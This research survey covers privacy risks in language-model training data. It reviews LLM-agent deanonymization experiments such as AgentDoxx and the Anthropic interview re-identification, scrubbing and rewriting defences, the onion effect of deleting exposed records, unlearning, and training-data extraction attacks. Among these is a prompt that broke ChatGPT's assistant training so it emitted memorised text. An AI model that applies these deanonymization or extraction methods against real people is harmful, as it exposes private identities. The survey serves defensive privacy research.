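In Brown and colleagues' example, one of Alice's friends asks her about custody of the children. The question doesn't mention a divorce, but a reader who knows how divorces work will infer one. If the question is private, a later message that calls Alice "single" may be private too, and it is hard to say which other messages also reveal the divorce.

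The secret may also appear in many people's messages, as it did during the year journalists spent working on the Panama Papers. An Enron employee emailed a spouse's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance, so the number ended up in a collection of emails by people the spouse had never worked with. Brown and colleagues argue that there is no number of people beyond which a shared fact stops being sensitive, since hundreds of staff may share a company credit card that outsiders must not see. They make the same objection to differential privacy, because its guarantee for a secret weakens with every record that repeats it.

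People manage all this by remembering a secret and judging whom to tell. Brown and colleagues thought language models were far from able to do this, and cited studies of chatbots that responded to talk of suicide or abuse by asking the user to repeat the question.

That evidence is out of date. Current models can easily infer a divorce from a question about custody, and in tests by Vats and colleagues, models found far more sensitive details than Presidio did. The point about missing context has held up better, because even a more capable model has no access to facts that nobody wrote down. A defender could delete everything that might be private in some context, but Brown and colleagues expect that this would remove almost all the text, a prediction that experiments can test.

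### Training only on text meant for the public

They propose judging sources instead of passages, and training only on text that its writers intended for everyone. The company in the running example wouldn't train on its mail at all. This fully protects against an attacker who will take any record, because every record the attacker could extract is one its writer meant strangers to read.

The rule is much stricter than allowing anything on the open web. Anyone can download the Enron emails, but Enron's staff wrote them for each other. Other pages contain leaked documents, posts that people made public by mistake, or home addresses that someone published to harass the occupant. Writers also correct or delete text, but a model trained on the earlier version keeps it.

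Asking for permission doesn't solve the problem either. Brown and colleagues point out that even specialists only partly understand the risks, so an ordinary user can hardly give informed consent. Consent would also have to come from everyone the text concerns, because Dana could withhold her own emails but not her colleague's.

Text in the public domain or under an open licence is probably the nearest practical substitute. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources. But a licence to copy a text doesn't show that the people mentioned in it wanted it to be widely read. Brown and colleagues give the example of a developer who put a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details, which researchers later extracted from a language model. An open licence on the code would not have prevented this. For the rest of the web,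 *The German Commons* notes that it is hard to establish where a text came from and not feasible to get every author's consent.

The loss in general ability seems moderate. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on the Common Pile performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar training budgets but used unlicensed text. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares datasets more directly by training the same models on each. Models trained on two openly licensed collections, one built from the Common Pile, did worse at every scale than those trained on any curated collection with mixed or unspecified licences.

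A third permissive collection, MixtureVitae, nearly matched the average score of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered set of web pages. It came close because of two tests that reward text resembling instructions. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae scored 0.59.

A company would lose more by giving up its own data. In Huang and colleagues' Enron experiment, fine-tuning on private mail made the model much better at predicting such mail, and the rule would forbid that fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues allow one exception, which is that a model trained on public text can learn from a user's private data if the model stays with that user. Tom could have a model trained on his own mailbox, since it could repeat Dana's news only to Tom, who has already read it, but the staff couldn't share a model trained on private mail.

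Text written for the public can still cause harm if it identifies a writer who wanted to stay anonymous. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) discusses an online comment by someone who had walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there. A few more clues like this could reveal the writer's name.

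### From clues to names

Researchers have known for decades that a few harmless facts can single a person out. In the best-known case, two researchers matched anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released to public profiles on another site. Such attacks used to need data in tables or a patient investigator, but language models now make them possible with ordinary prose.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and account handles from a summary of each user's posts, then asked the agent, which could search the web, who the person was. It identified 226 correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

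They also built a version that can search a large population. A language model summarises what each account reveals, and software turns the summaries into vectors and finds the 100 accounts closest to a given LinkedIn profile. Another model picks the most likely match, and a third checks it and assigns a confidence level. The system searched about 89,000 accounts and found 45.1% of the people at a confidence threshold where 99% of its answers were right. An adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%.

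These users had linked their accounts openly, so they were probably less guarded than people who want to stay anonymous. The amount of text also matters. When Lermen and colleagues matched film fans across Reddit forums, with 90% of their matches correct, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

An attacker may not need to ask an AI agent for a name. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes worked out who someone was while doing a harmless task. When asked to identify people in the Netflix problem with the fewest known ratings, agents identified 79.2% of them, compared with 56.0% for a classical method.

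The most realistic case involves interviews that Anthropic had redacted before publishing them in December 2025. The 1,250 interviews covered how people use AI at work, and 125 were with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 in which a scientist discussed published work and had a language model search the web for that work. The model found the publication in six cases, at under 50 cents and about four minutes each. Some were theses, which have a single author. Several interviewees had criticised colleagues or admitted to weak technical skills.

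Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews and believe they named nine correctly.

A warning from Li supports Brown and colleagues' argument about time. One interviewee described a project that seemed to be still under review. No search could find the paper then, but anyone may be able to find it once it is published. An editor who tested that interview before release would have judged it safe.

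### AgentDoxx

The interviews came without the interviewees' identities, so neither team could be sure of its matches. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, first searched all 1,250 interviews themselves. They counted a match only if repeated searches kept leading to the same name, and found 43 (3.4%). They then built a test from 822 artificial interviews about real people whose identities they knew.

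The people came from r/IAmA, a section of Reddit where users say who they are and invite questions. Wen and Li kept those who had linked to at least one working web page with usable details. A language model extracted facts about each person from the pages, and GPT-5.4-mini, instructed to describe employers and publications without naming them, turned those facts into an eight-question interview about AI at work. Two more models checked for exposed identifiers and factual mistakes, and people reviewed what the models flagged. All personal names were removed before the test. When 30 volunteers tried to tell the artificial interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

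Wen and Li tested nine models in 15 configurations, varying how much the models reasoned and whether they could search the web. They asked the models directly for the interviewee's identity. Models with web access could make up to ten searches, and the researchers removed any results from r/IAmA.

The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people, and two of them used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards. Average times ranged from 41 seconds to a little over four minutes per interview. The models also produced many wrong names, but for the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised the share of correct names from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could run thousands of transcripts and discard the doubtful results.

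Finding the right page was the difficult part. When the person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the model answered correctly 91% of the time. On average, the configurations confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, probably because few people share a professor's research record, while an actor shares each credit with a whole cast.

Without web access, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people using only what they had learned in training. The rule about public text therefore protects those who wrote the training data, but not people whose details appear somewhere else. A model trained only on pages that people wanted others to read could still help someone put a name to a scrubbed medical note.

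### What survives masking

Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 of the transcripts, with 12 of the configurations as attackers. They used Presidio for ordinary scrubbing, and trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to mark the passages that had revealed people's identities.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masking | 0.42% | 62.0% |
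| Marked passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Presidio masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Marked passages redacted | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked the transcripts, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a span of years. Presidio had little left to remove because the names were already gone. The result therefore understates how much Presidio would protect untouched text, but it is a fair test of whether removing names is enough.

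Instructing models not to identify anyone lowered the average identification rate to 21.6%, further than any change to the text did. But in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, it had already found the name while searching. An attacker who writes the prompt would leave the instruction out.

The 85.3% failure rate for masking applies only to a sample that Wen and Li drew from the 506 transcripts, out of 822, that at least one configuration had already identified. If the same share held for all 506, attackers would still name about 53% of the full set after masking. This estimate is probably too high, because the sample leans towards easy cases. Before masking, the best configurations identified 97% of the sample, but none can have identified more than about 78% of the 506.

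The people were also unusually easy to trace. All of them had chosen to go public and had a web page, and more than 40% were journalists, filmmakers or heads of companies. Wen and Li say their figures are not an estimate for the general population. The 3.4% from the real interviews is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary professional, although their strict checks may have excluded some correct matches.

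### Identifying a person and extracting a record

Every attacker in these experiments starts with the text. Someone who attacks a language model has to get the text out first, and none of these results shows how often that would work. If the attacker needs to do both, the chance of harm is

$$\Pr[\text{extract the record}] \times \Pr[\text{identify the person} \mid \text{record}].$$

Deduplication and differential privacy reduce the first factor. Masking names reduces the second, but the AgentDoxx results suggest the reduction is small for people with a public profile. A company that relies on masking alone therefore depends mostly on the model not reproducing the company's records.

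The second factor is probably smaller for extracted text than for a published interview. The artificial interviews were about 800 words long, while the email to Tom has about 50. An attacker may also get only a fragment, with some words wrong, and has to work out whether the model made it up. But an attacker who knows the company needs far fewer clues. Even with every name masked, the email would still mention a woman on the team whose husband left in March and who has a hearing on Thursday, and most of the office could work out who she was.

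Xin and colleagues tested an attacker with this sort of inside knowledge. The attacker knows three facts about a patient, worded differently from the medical record, and uses them to find the closest match in a scrubbed dataset. After a commercial tool had removed identifiers, the attacker could still infer 74% of the original information. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the private records and had it write artificial records to publish instead. The attacker could still recover 48% of the information from those.

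Adding differential privacy to the fine-tuning gave the best protection, but it made the artificial notes so poor that a model answered medical questions better without any notes.

Either risk can cause harm without the other. The marigold password works for whoever extracts it, even if they never learn who wrote the email. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no extraction, in which a cancer survivor tells a chatbot about a fear of relapse and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's answers never mention cancer, but they mention regular hospital visits, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The law did not require the applicant to declare the illness. No record leaked and each step was lawful, but information from a private conversation still affected the insurer's assessment.

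### Rewriting instead of masking

Supporters of scrubbing can fairly reply that these experiments mostly defeated an old method. A language model that can spot identifying clues can also remove them.

Staab and colleagues used one model to guess eight things about the writer of a comment, such as age, occupation and location, and to identify the words that revealed them. A second model rewrote those words, and the first then guessed again. On Reddit comments from 426 people, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the details correctly from the original text, 66.3% after masking with a commercial tool from Microsoft, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. The gap between masking and rewriting was widest for precise facts. GPT-4 named the right city for 24.6% of the location labels after masking, but for only 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting.

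Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. A model may guess that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman even when the writer never says so. The rewritten comments also read better. In one study, 50 participants considered 93% of them usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked comments.

An attacker with web search is a harder test, because an unusual hobby or project can be as revealing as a city. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that a search agent had identified. Their system, AURA, first uses a model with web access to list details that might identify the interviewee. It then rewrites the transcript until a model can no longer infer those details, and compares the result with the original to find the passages that had to change. It blanks out only those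 passages, drafts several replacements, and chooses the version that leaks least, breaking ties in favour of the one that keeps more useful content.

The table shows how many of the 53 interviewees each attacker identified after each treatment. The last column shows the share of usable detail that survived, as judged by another language model. Usable detail means facts about the interviewee paired with what that person said.

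| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio masking | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Method of Staab and colleagues | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, using GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, using an open-weight Qwen model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
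| Word-by-word DP, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Word-by-word DP, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

Masking left between half and three quarters of these people identifiable. The versions of AURA that tailored the list of attributes to each interview left at most seven people identifiable and kept roughly three quarters of the detail. Much of the gain came from tailoring the list. When AURA hid only the eight standard attributes, attackers identified between three and 14 people. A single rewrite helped much less, especially when the prompt asked the model to preserve a lot.

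The last two rows are for a method that uses differential privacy to replace words at random, with a guarantee for each token, rather than to train the model. It ruined the text even at settings too weak to give a strong guarantee.

These results count against Brown and colleagues' prediction that thorough scrubbing would leave almost nothing. Software found clues that no fixed list contains, and most of the content remained after scrubbing. The evidence is still thin, with 53 transcripts and three attackers, and Li and colleagues offer no guarantee against a stronger attacker. Results also varied by attacker. GPT-5.4-mini found six or seven people where Gemini-3-Flash found zero to three.

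### When the rewritten text is false

Rewriting can also deliberately mislead an attacker. *IncogniText* (2024) describes a method that edits text to suggest a wrong age or occupation, and reports that it cut the leakage of private attributes by more than 90%.

Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, show why such figures need care. If a model gives the true answer a probability $\pi$ without the text and $p$ with it, one natural measure of leakage is

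$$\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{p-\pi}{1-\pi}\right)\right).$$

The score is zero when the text gives the model no information, but also when it leads the model to a false conclusion. Duong and colleagues built a deliberately bad editor that swapped the sex of people in medical case descriptions, writing "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". The swap misled the model for 74% of the people, and the editor got a better score than any proper editor on the same cases. When the researchers told the model about the swap, its average probability for the true answer rose from 0.252 to 0.769, which shows that the edited text still contained the information.

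Replacing a detail with a random false value is safer than swapping it by a fixed rule, because no rule can reverse a random replacement. But in the AgentDoxx test, some attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also point to somebody else, who then bears the consequences. They also make poor training data, because a model trained on invented diagnoses will learn false medical information.

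### Rewriting as a defence for training data

A company could afford to rewrite its emails. Staab and colleagues put the cost of their most expensive version below 3.5 cents per comment per round. At that rate, one round on 500,000 emails as short as those comments would cost at most about $17,500. The company could run open-weight models on its own machines to avoid sending the emails to anyone else. The cost would be much harder to justify for trillions of words of web text.

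Rewriting would help against an attacker who will take any record, since the model might still output the email, but the email would reveal less about the people in it. But the existing tools would have to change. The tools from Staab and colleagues and from Li and colleagues hide the writer or speaker. The colleague wrote the email to Tom, so the tools might disguise the colleague's job and leave in the mention of Dana's hearing. They also aren't designed to look for passwords.

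The company could set the software to protect everyone mentioned and to remove credentials and family matters. But the company would then be deciding in advance what counts as private, and the software still could not detect that a planned merger is secret this month and public the next. None of these studies trained a model on rewritten text and then tried to extract that text, so nobody knows yet how much such a model would leak.

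## Whether removing the most exposed records protects the rest

Scrubbing and rewriting tools assess a record by its content. The company could instead measure which emails its model has memorised most strongly and delete those, whatever they contain. *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (2017) recommended this for datasets in which only a few records are at high risk. In its example, the highest risk score for a classifier trained on 1.6 million records was 3.09. Deleting the record with that score lowered the highest score among the rest to 0.65. The paper also warned that deleting the next record might not help further.

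### A test with 200,000 image classifiers

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested whether removing the most exposed records protects the rest. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training photographs. To score how exposed each photograph was, they first trained 200,000 small classifiers, each of which took 16 seconds on a graphics card. Each classifier trained on a random half of the photographs, so about 100,000 classifiers trained on any given photograph and the rest did not.

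The membership attack uses the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores for a photograph. For each photograph, the attacker fits one bell curve to the gaps from classifiers that trained on it and another to the gaps from classifiers that didn't. The attacker then measures the gap in the target classifier and guesses whether it trained on the photograph based on which curve fits better. A photograph's exposure score is the share of classifiers for which this guess is right, so 50% means the attacker does no better than chance.

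Carlini and colleagues deleted the 5,000 photographs with the highest scores, which were mostly odd or mislabelled. They trained new classifiers on the other 45,000 and ran the attack again. The new classifiers were at most two percentage points less accurate. These are the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

| Photographs attacked | Photographs available for training | True-positive rate |
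|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed | All 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 | Only those 45,000 | 0.6% |

If deletion had no effect on the photographs that stayed, the attack's success rate would have fallen by a factor of 15, from 1.5% to about 0.1%, as the middle row shows. It fell only to 0.6%. Each new classifier trained on about 22,500 photographs, so the attack identified about 135 of them rather than the expected 22 or so. Carlini and colleagues call this the *onion effect*, because removing the most exposed layer of records exposes the layer below it.

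Deletion did even worse in a later test. *MIST* (2023) used a different type of classifier and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with more categories. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 25.65% of the training photographs. Deleting 1,000 of the vulnerable ones should have lowered that share to 20.65%, but the share rose to 26.53%.

### Why other records become exposed

Carlini and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for their result. Exposure scores from two separate sets of 100,000 classifiers had a correlation of 0.9998 and agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photographs, so noisy scores are unlikely to have made photographs look newly exposed by chance. Deleting 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 safest, hardly changed the attack's success rate, so the result probably didn't arise because each remaining photograph matters more in a smaller training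 set.

Duplicates weren't the cause either, since the effect persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 of them. The last possibility was that a classifier can memorise only a limited number of unusual photographs, so deleting some frees capacity to memorise others. To test this, the researchers replaced the deleted photographs with 5,000 from CIFAR-100 and gave them random labels, which a classifier can learn only by memorising. The added photographs gave the remaining ones almost no protection.

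Their preferred explanation is that a record is unusual only in comparison with the records around it. They illustrate this with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. Suppose one class has examples at 1, 2 and 4 on a line, and the other at 8, 9 and 11. The boundary is at 6, halfway between 4 and 8, and reveals something about those two examples but nothing about the other four. If someone deletes 4 and 8 to protect them, the boundary moves to 5.5, halfway between 2 and 9, and reveals something about those two instead.

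Neural networks have no such explicit rule, but Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern. They measured the attack's *advantage*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack:

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times \text{success rate} - 1.$$

For the ten photographs whose exposure increased most after the deletion, excluding duplicates, the attack's average advantage rose from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting 25 carefully chosen photographs for each of the ten produced more than half of that rise. In one case, deleting ten photographs raised the attack's success rate from 66% to 81%.

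So a few similar records can hide one another. In the company's mail, a few other odd notes about the server might hide the message to Tom. Most records lose less protection when others are deleted. For ten photographs chosen at random, deleting the 25 most influential others raised the attacker's advantage by only 0.08. For ten that had been almost perfectly safe, it rose from 0.02 to 0.14.

### Planted email addresses

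These experiments used small photographs, and the attacker only had to decide whether a photograph was in the training data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) studied extraction from language models. The researchers inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia articles, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. Email addresses are easy to count, so they are a convenient stand-in for secrets that no search can find, although a company could scrub the addresses themselves.

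To look for leaks, the researchers gave the model 25,000 short snippets of web text. They let it write 256 tokens after each one and searched the output for addresses from the training data. They then deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on what was left, and repeated the attack with the same snippets. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others. After four rounds of deletion, no more addresses came out, though different prompts might still have extracted some.

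Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining alone can change which addresses a model reveals, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged data as controls. In all five trials, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than the controls, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The newly exposed addresses had probably been close to leaking from the start. The original model predicted them about as well as the addresses it leaked, and better than those that no model leaked.

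The effect is real, but it involved few addresses. In the deletion tests, the model always wrote its most probable next token, and it leaked fewer than one address in a thousand even before any deletion. The researchers repeated some of their other experiments on newer models, including Llama 3 8B, but these results don't show how many people a deletion would expose in a current large model.

### Whether the people who stay are worse off

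Another experiment by Borkar and colleagues suggests that deleting some people's records usually helps protect the people whose records remain. They trained ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses, the second on the same tenth plus another, and so on. This time they sampled each token at random from the model's 40 most probable, which brings out far more addresses. The attack extracted 5 addresses from the first model. It extracted 39 addresses from that same tenth when the model was trained on the full set, so adding other people's addresses had made these easier to extract.

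The same results, read in reverse, show what happens when a tenth of the people withdraw their addresses. The model trained on every address revealed 251 of those in the first nine tenths, while the model trained without the last tenth revealed only 216 of them. This fits with the deletion tests, because removing some people's addresses can lower the total number of leaks and still expose a few people who had been safe.

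*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) makes a similar point about the onion effect. Overall risk still falls after a deletion, so the paper proposes repeatedly finding and deleting the most exposed records. It identifies them from losses that training software already computes, so a company wouldn't need to train thousands of extra models. The method may reduce the computation needed, but repetition seems unlikely to make deletion much more effective. Carlini and colleagues had already tried deleting 100 photographs at a time over 50 rounds. The results were almost identical to those from deleting 5,000 at once, and more than 80% of the deleted photographs were the same.

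Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) report a more general harm in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*. They removed images from trained classifiers in five ways, including full retraining, and ran a standard membership attack before and after. The share of remaining images that the attack correctly flagged as training data rose by 3 to 15 percentage points in all 15 combinations of method and dataset. However, the comparison leaves out the false-positive rate, which may have risen too. The result is also hard to reconcile with Carlini and colleagues' finding that deleting random photographs changed almost nothing, since Fu and colleagues did not target the most exposed images either.

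In a language model, removing some people's details can seem to protect everyone else. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Enron emails and news. When they prompted it directly for personal details in the emails, 14.5% of its answers were correct. They then used reverse training to make the model unlearn a fifth of the details. The rate fell below 0.5% both for those details and for the other four fifths, which they had not targeted.

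Most of this protection was superficial. After brief fine-tuning on 50 examples, the model answered correctly about 54% of the time for both groups. A model that had never seen the emails reached only 13% after similar fine-tuning. Another unlearning method, which is meant to overwrite the details with substitutes, did harm immediately, in one version raising the rate of correct answers about the untouched details from 14.5% to 38.9%.

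Chen and colleagues found that unlearning one detail mostly affected others whose gradients pushed the model's weights in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.73. A person's place in the network of who emailed whom predicted almost nothing about whether their details would be affected, so it would be hard for a company to know whom to warn.

Carlini and colleagues conclude from the onion effect that defences against memorisation are unlikely to work unless they have rigorous guarantees. Their experiments support this for deletion but not for every other defence. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a method that keeps the most exposed records but gives them less weight in training, and adds noise to every training step. On one benchmark, the risk fell for those records and for the rest. Risk did not visibly move to other records, though nobody has examined this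 in detail.

### What this means for deletion requests

Suppose Dana asks the company to remove the email about her, and the company retrains its model without it. This protects Dana as far as that email is concerned, but it may expose someone else. Carlini and colleagues note that the people who look most at risk may be the first to ask for deletion, and in their experiment, removing the records most at risk exposed others.

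Carlini and colleagues also describe how an attacker could deliberately expose a particular record by getting others deleted. For example, a coworker who had written the other odd notes about the server could ask the company to delete them, which might make the email to Tom easier to detect. To choose well, the attacker would need to know which records shield the target. They estimated this from a very large number of trained models, so most people probably couldn't carry out the attack.

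It is easier to compare the model before and after a deletion. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, studied this with image classifiers. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker computes

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x).$$

Deleting records hardly changes a classifier's confidence about images it has memorised and still trains on, but tends to shift its confidence about images it has never seen. A change near zero therefore suggests that an image is still in the training data. Someone who requests a deletion is well placed to measure this change, since they may need access to the model from before and after the deletion to check that the company complied.

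The comparison can also reveal who asked to be deleted. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a very small language model, Pythia-70m, to classify texts, then retrained it without some of them. By querying both versions, their attack sorted texts into deleted, kept and never used. Its F1 score was 74% on one dataset and 64% on another, compared with about 33% for guessing. If the attack also worked on the company's mail, a colleague with a copy of the email about Dana could learn that somebody had wanted it removed. The company can reduce the risk by withdrawing the old model, but not if it has already released the weights.

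Retraining may also miss part of a record's influence. Some developers use private data only to choose which public data to train on. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) showed with images that the resulting models can still reveal which private records guided the choice. To attack the finished model, they first had to plant a few crafted images in the public collection. To honour Dana's request fully, the company would have to repeat any selection that had used her email.

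### Why one audit is not enough

A company might test its model once before release and tell staff that their emails are safe. Carlini and colleagues argue that the result holds only for the exact model and dataset tested. Tom's colleague could be told, correctly, that the risk is low, decide not to ask for deletion, and become exposed a month later because other people asked for their emails to be deleted.

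Records can also become exposed when nobody deletes anything. Borkar and colleagues saved copies of their model throughout fine-tuning and tried to extract addresses from each one. They couldn't extract some addresses soon after the model trained on them, but could after it had trained on other text. They call this *assisted memorisation*, and in their experiments it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. It also occurred in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B and was less common in the smaller versions of GPT-2, so it doesn't seem to be limited to small models.

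The researchers then tested whether these addresses would have become extractable regardless of what the model trained on next. For each of four addresses, they went back to the point where the model had first seen it and continued training on fresh text, repeating this seven times. The addresses became extractable in only about 36% of these runs, so the later text affected whether they leaked.

The main trigger was text that shared fragments with the address. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases of assisted memorisation across all the runs. When they removed later text containing the names in those addresses and repeated the training, only 10 of the 177 still appeared. A model might therefore reveal an address that begins with Dana's name after it trains on messages about another Dana.

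This is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes someone else's model, because they may never have seen the earlier data and so can't check for it. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) that later fine-tuning could bring back addresses that models of up to four billion parameters no longer readily gave when asked directly. This happened even when the fine-tuning data contained no real private records. The effect was much weaker when the model's developers had explicitly unlearned the addresses first.

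An audit would therefore have to be repeated after each deletion or round of training, and cover everything the model has ever trained on. It would also be more useful if it measured how close each record is to leaking. The addresses that surfaced after Borkar and colleagues' deletions already had unusually low perplexity in the original model, so testing perplexity might have flagged many of them in advance. A test that only counted extracted addresses would have missed them all.

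A differential privacy guarantee for one record holds even if other people's records change. At ε = 2, the limit on leakage from the email to Tom is the same whether the other 499,999 emails are kept or half are deleted, although each retraining after a deletion adds to the total ε.

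## How much models leak without a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee is worth its drawbacks only if models trained without one leak enough to matter. Published leakage rates range from under 1% to 100%, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Most of the 604 training passages that Carlini and colleagues recovered from GPT-2 in 2020 were dull, but 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. The attack also recovered the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document, and 21 random strings, such as ID codes, that nobody could have guessed. The nine random strings that the researchers list in detail each came from only one document, but that document repeated the string between 10 and 311 times. GPT-2 also trained on the whole dataset about 12 times, which gave it more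 chances to memorise each page.

The 604 passages are a minimum, since the researchers inspected only a small fraction of the text they generated. The output also depended heavily on the prompt, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a record is safe. GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi after "3.14159" and 799 after "pi is 3.14159". The researchers found 273 memorised passages by prompting with web text. None of these came back reliably from the same prompt, but nearly all did when the prompt contained everything that preceded the memorised part.

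The next large measurement was *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023, later version 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and automatically searched the output for runs of 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. The six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model produced them at a rate of only 0.22%, but that came to 591,475 different runs. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million.

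Earlier attacks didn't work on ChatGPT, whose developers had trained it to answer as an assistant instead of continuing text. Nasr and colleagues found an unusual kind of prompt that broke this behaviour and made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as normal. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that summarises the work, concludes that alignment training is not enough to stop a model from reproducing memorised text. The factor of 150 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much ChatGPT leaked to ordinary users.

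### Repeated attempts

Real attackers can try more than once and can often query several versions of a model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) measured how much this helps. It tested Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. Each test gave a model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. An attacker who pooled results from different prompt lengths, model sizes or stages of training, two of these at a time, extracted two to three times as many passages as a single attempt did. Pooling still worked on models trained on deduplicated data, although they leaked less overall.

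More and colleagues also tested 2,000 personal details from Pythia's training data, using the text just before each detail as the prompt. The best single model revealed 22% of them. Pooling models of different sizes raised this to 31%, and pooling versions from different stages of training raised it to 33%. A real attacker, unlike the researchers, would not have the right answers to check against and would have to work out which outputs were correct.

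In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the email addresses of 308 people from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters whose pre-training data included the Enron emails. They queried the original model first and then a fine-tuned version. The table shows the share of addresses they recovered with the best single query and with 256 queries per person.

| What the attacker has | Original, one query | Original, 256 queries | Fine-tuned, one query | Fine-tuned, 256 queries |
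|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 2.6% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 58.1% |
| The text before the address | 15.6% | 39.0% | 49.6% | 73.1% |

(Another table in the paper gives 33.6% instead of 39.0%.)

Some of these successes are probably good guesses. Nakka and colleagues note that an email address often contains its owner's name, so a model that has learned a company's usual format could produce addresses it never memorised. A person's name doesn't help a model guess their phone number. When prompted with names alone, the original model produced the phone numbers of only 0.5% of 436 people, or about two, in 256 queries. This rose to 11.7% when the prompt was the text before the number.

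An attacker can also check whether an extracted address is real, for example by sending a message to it, and use the confirmed addresses to improve the next round of prompts. Over ten rounds, this raised the average success rate from 4–7% to 8–10.5%, depending on the wording of the prompt.

### Leaks that nobody asked for

All these researchers were trying to extract training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often models reproduce it when nobody is trying to extract it. The study tested three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and searched each model's entire training data for matches. It collected about 10,000 outputs for each way of starting the model and counted those containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The ranges cover four combinations of model and dataset.

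| What the model starts from | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

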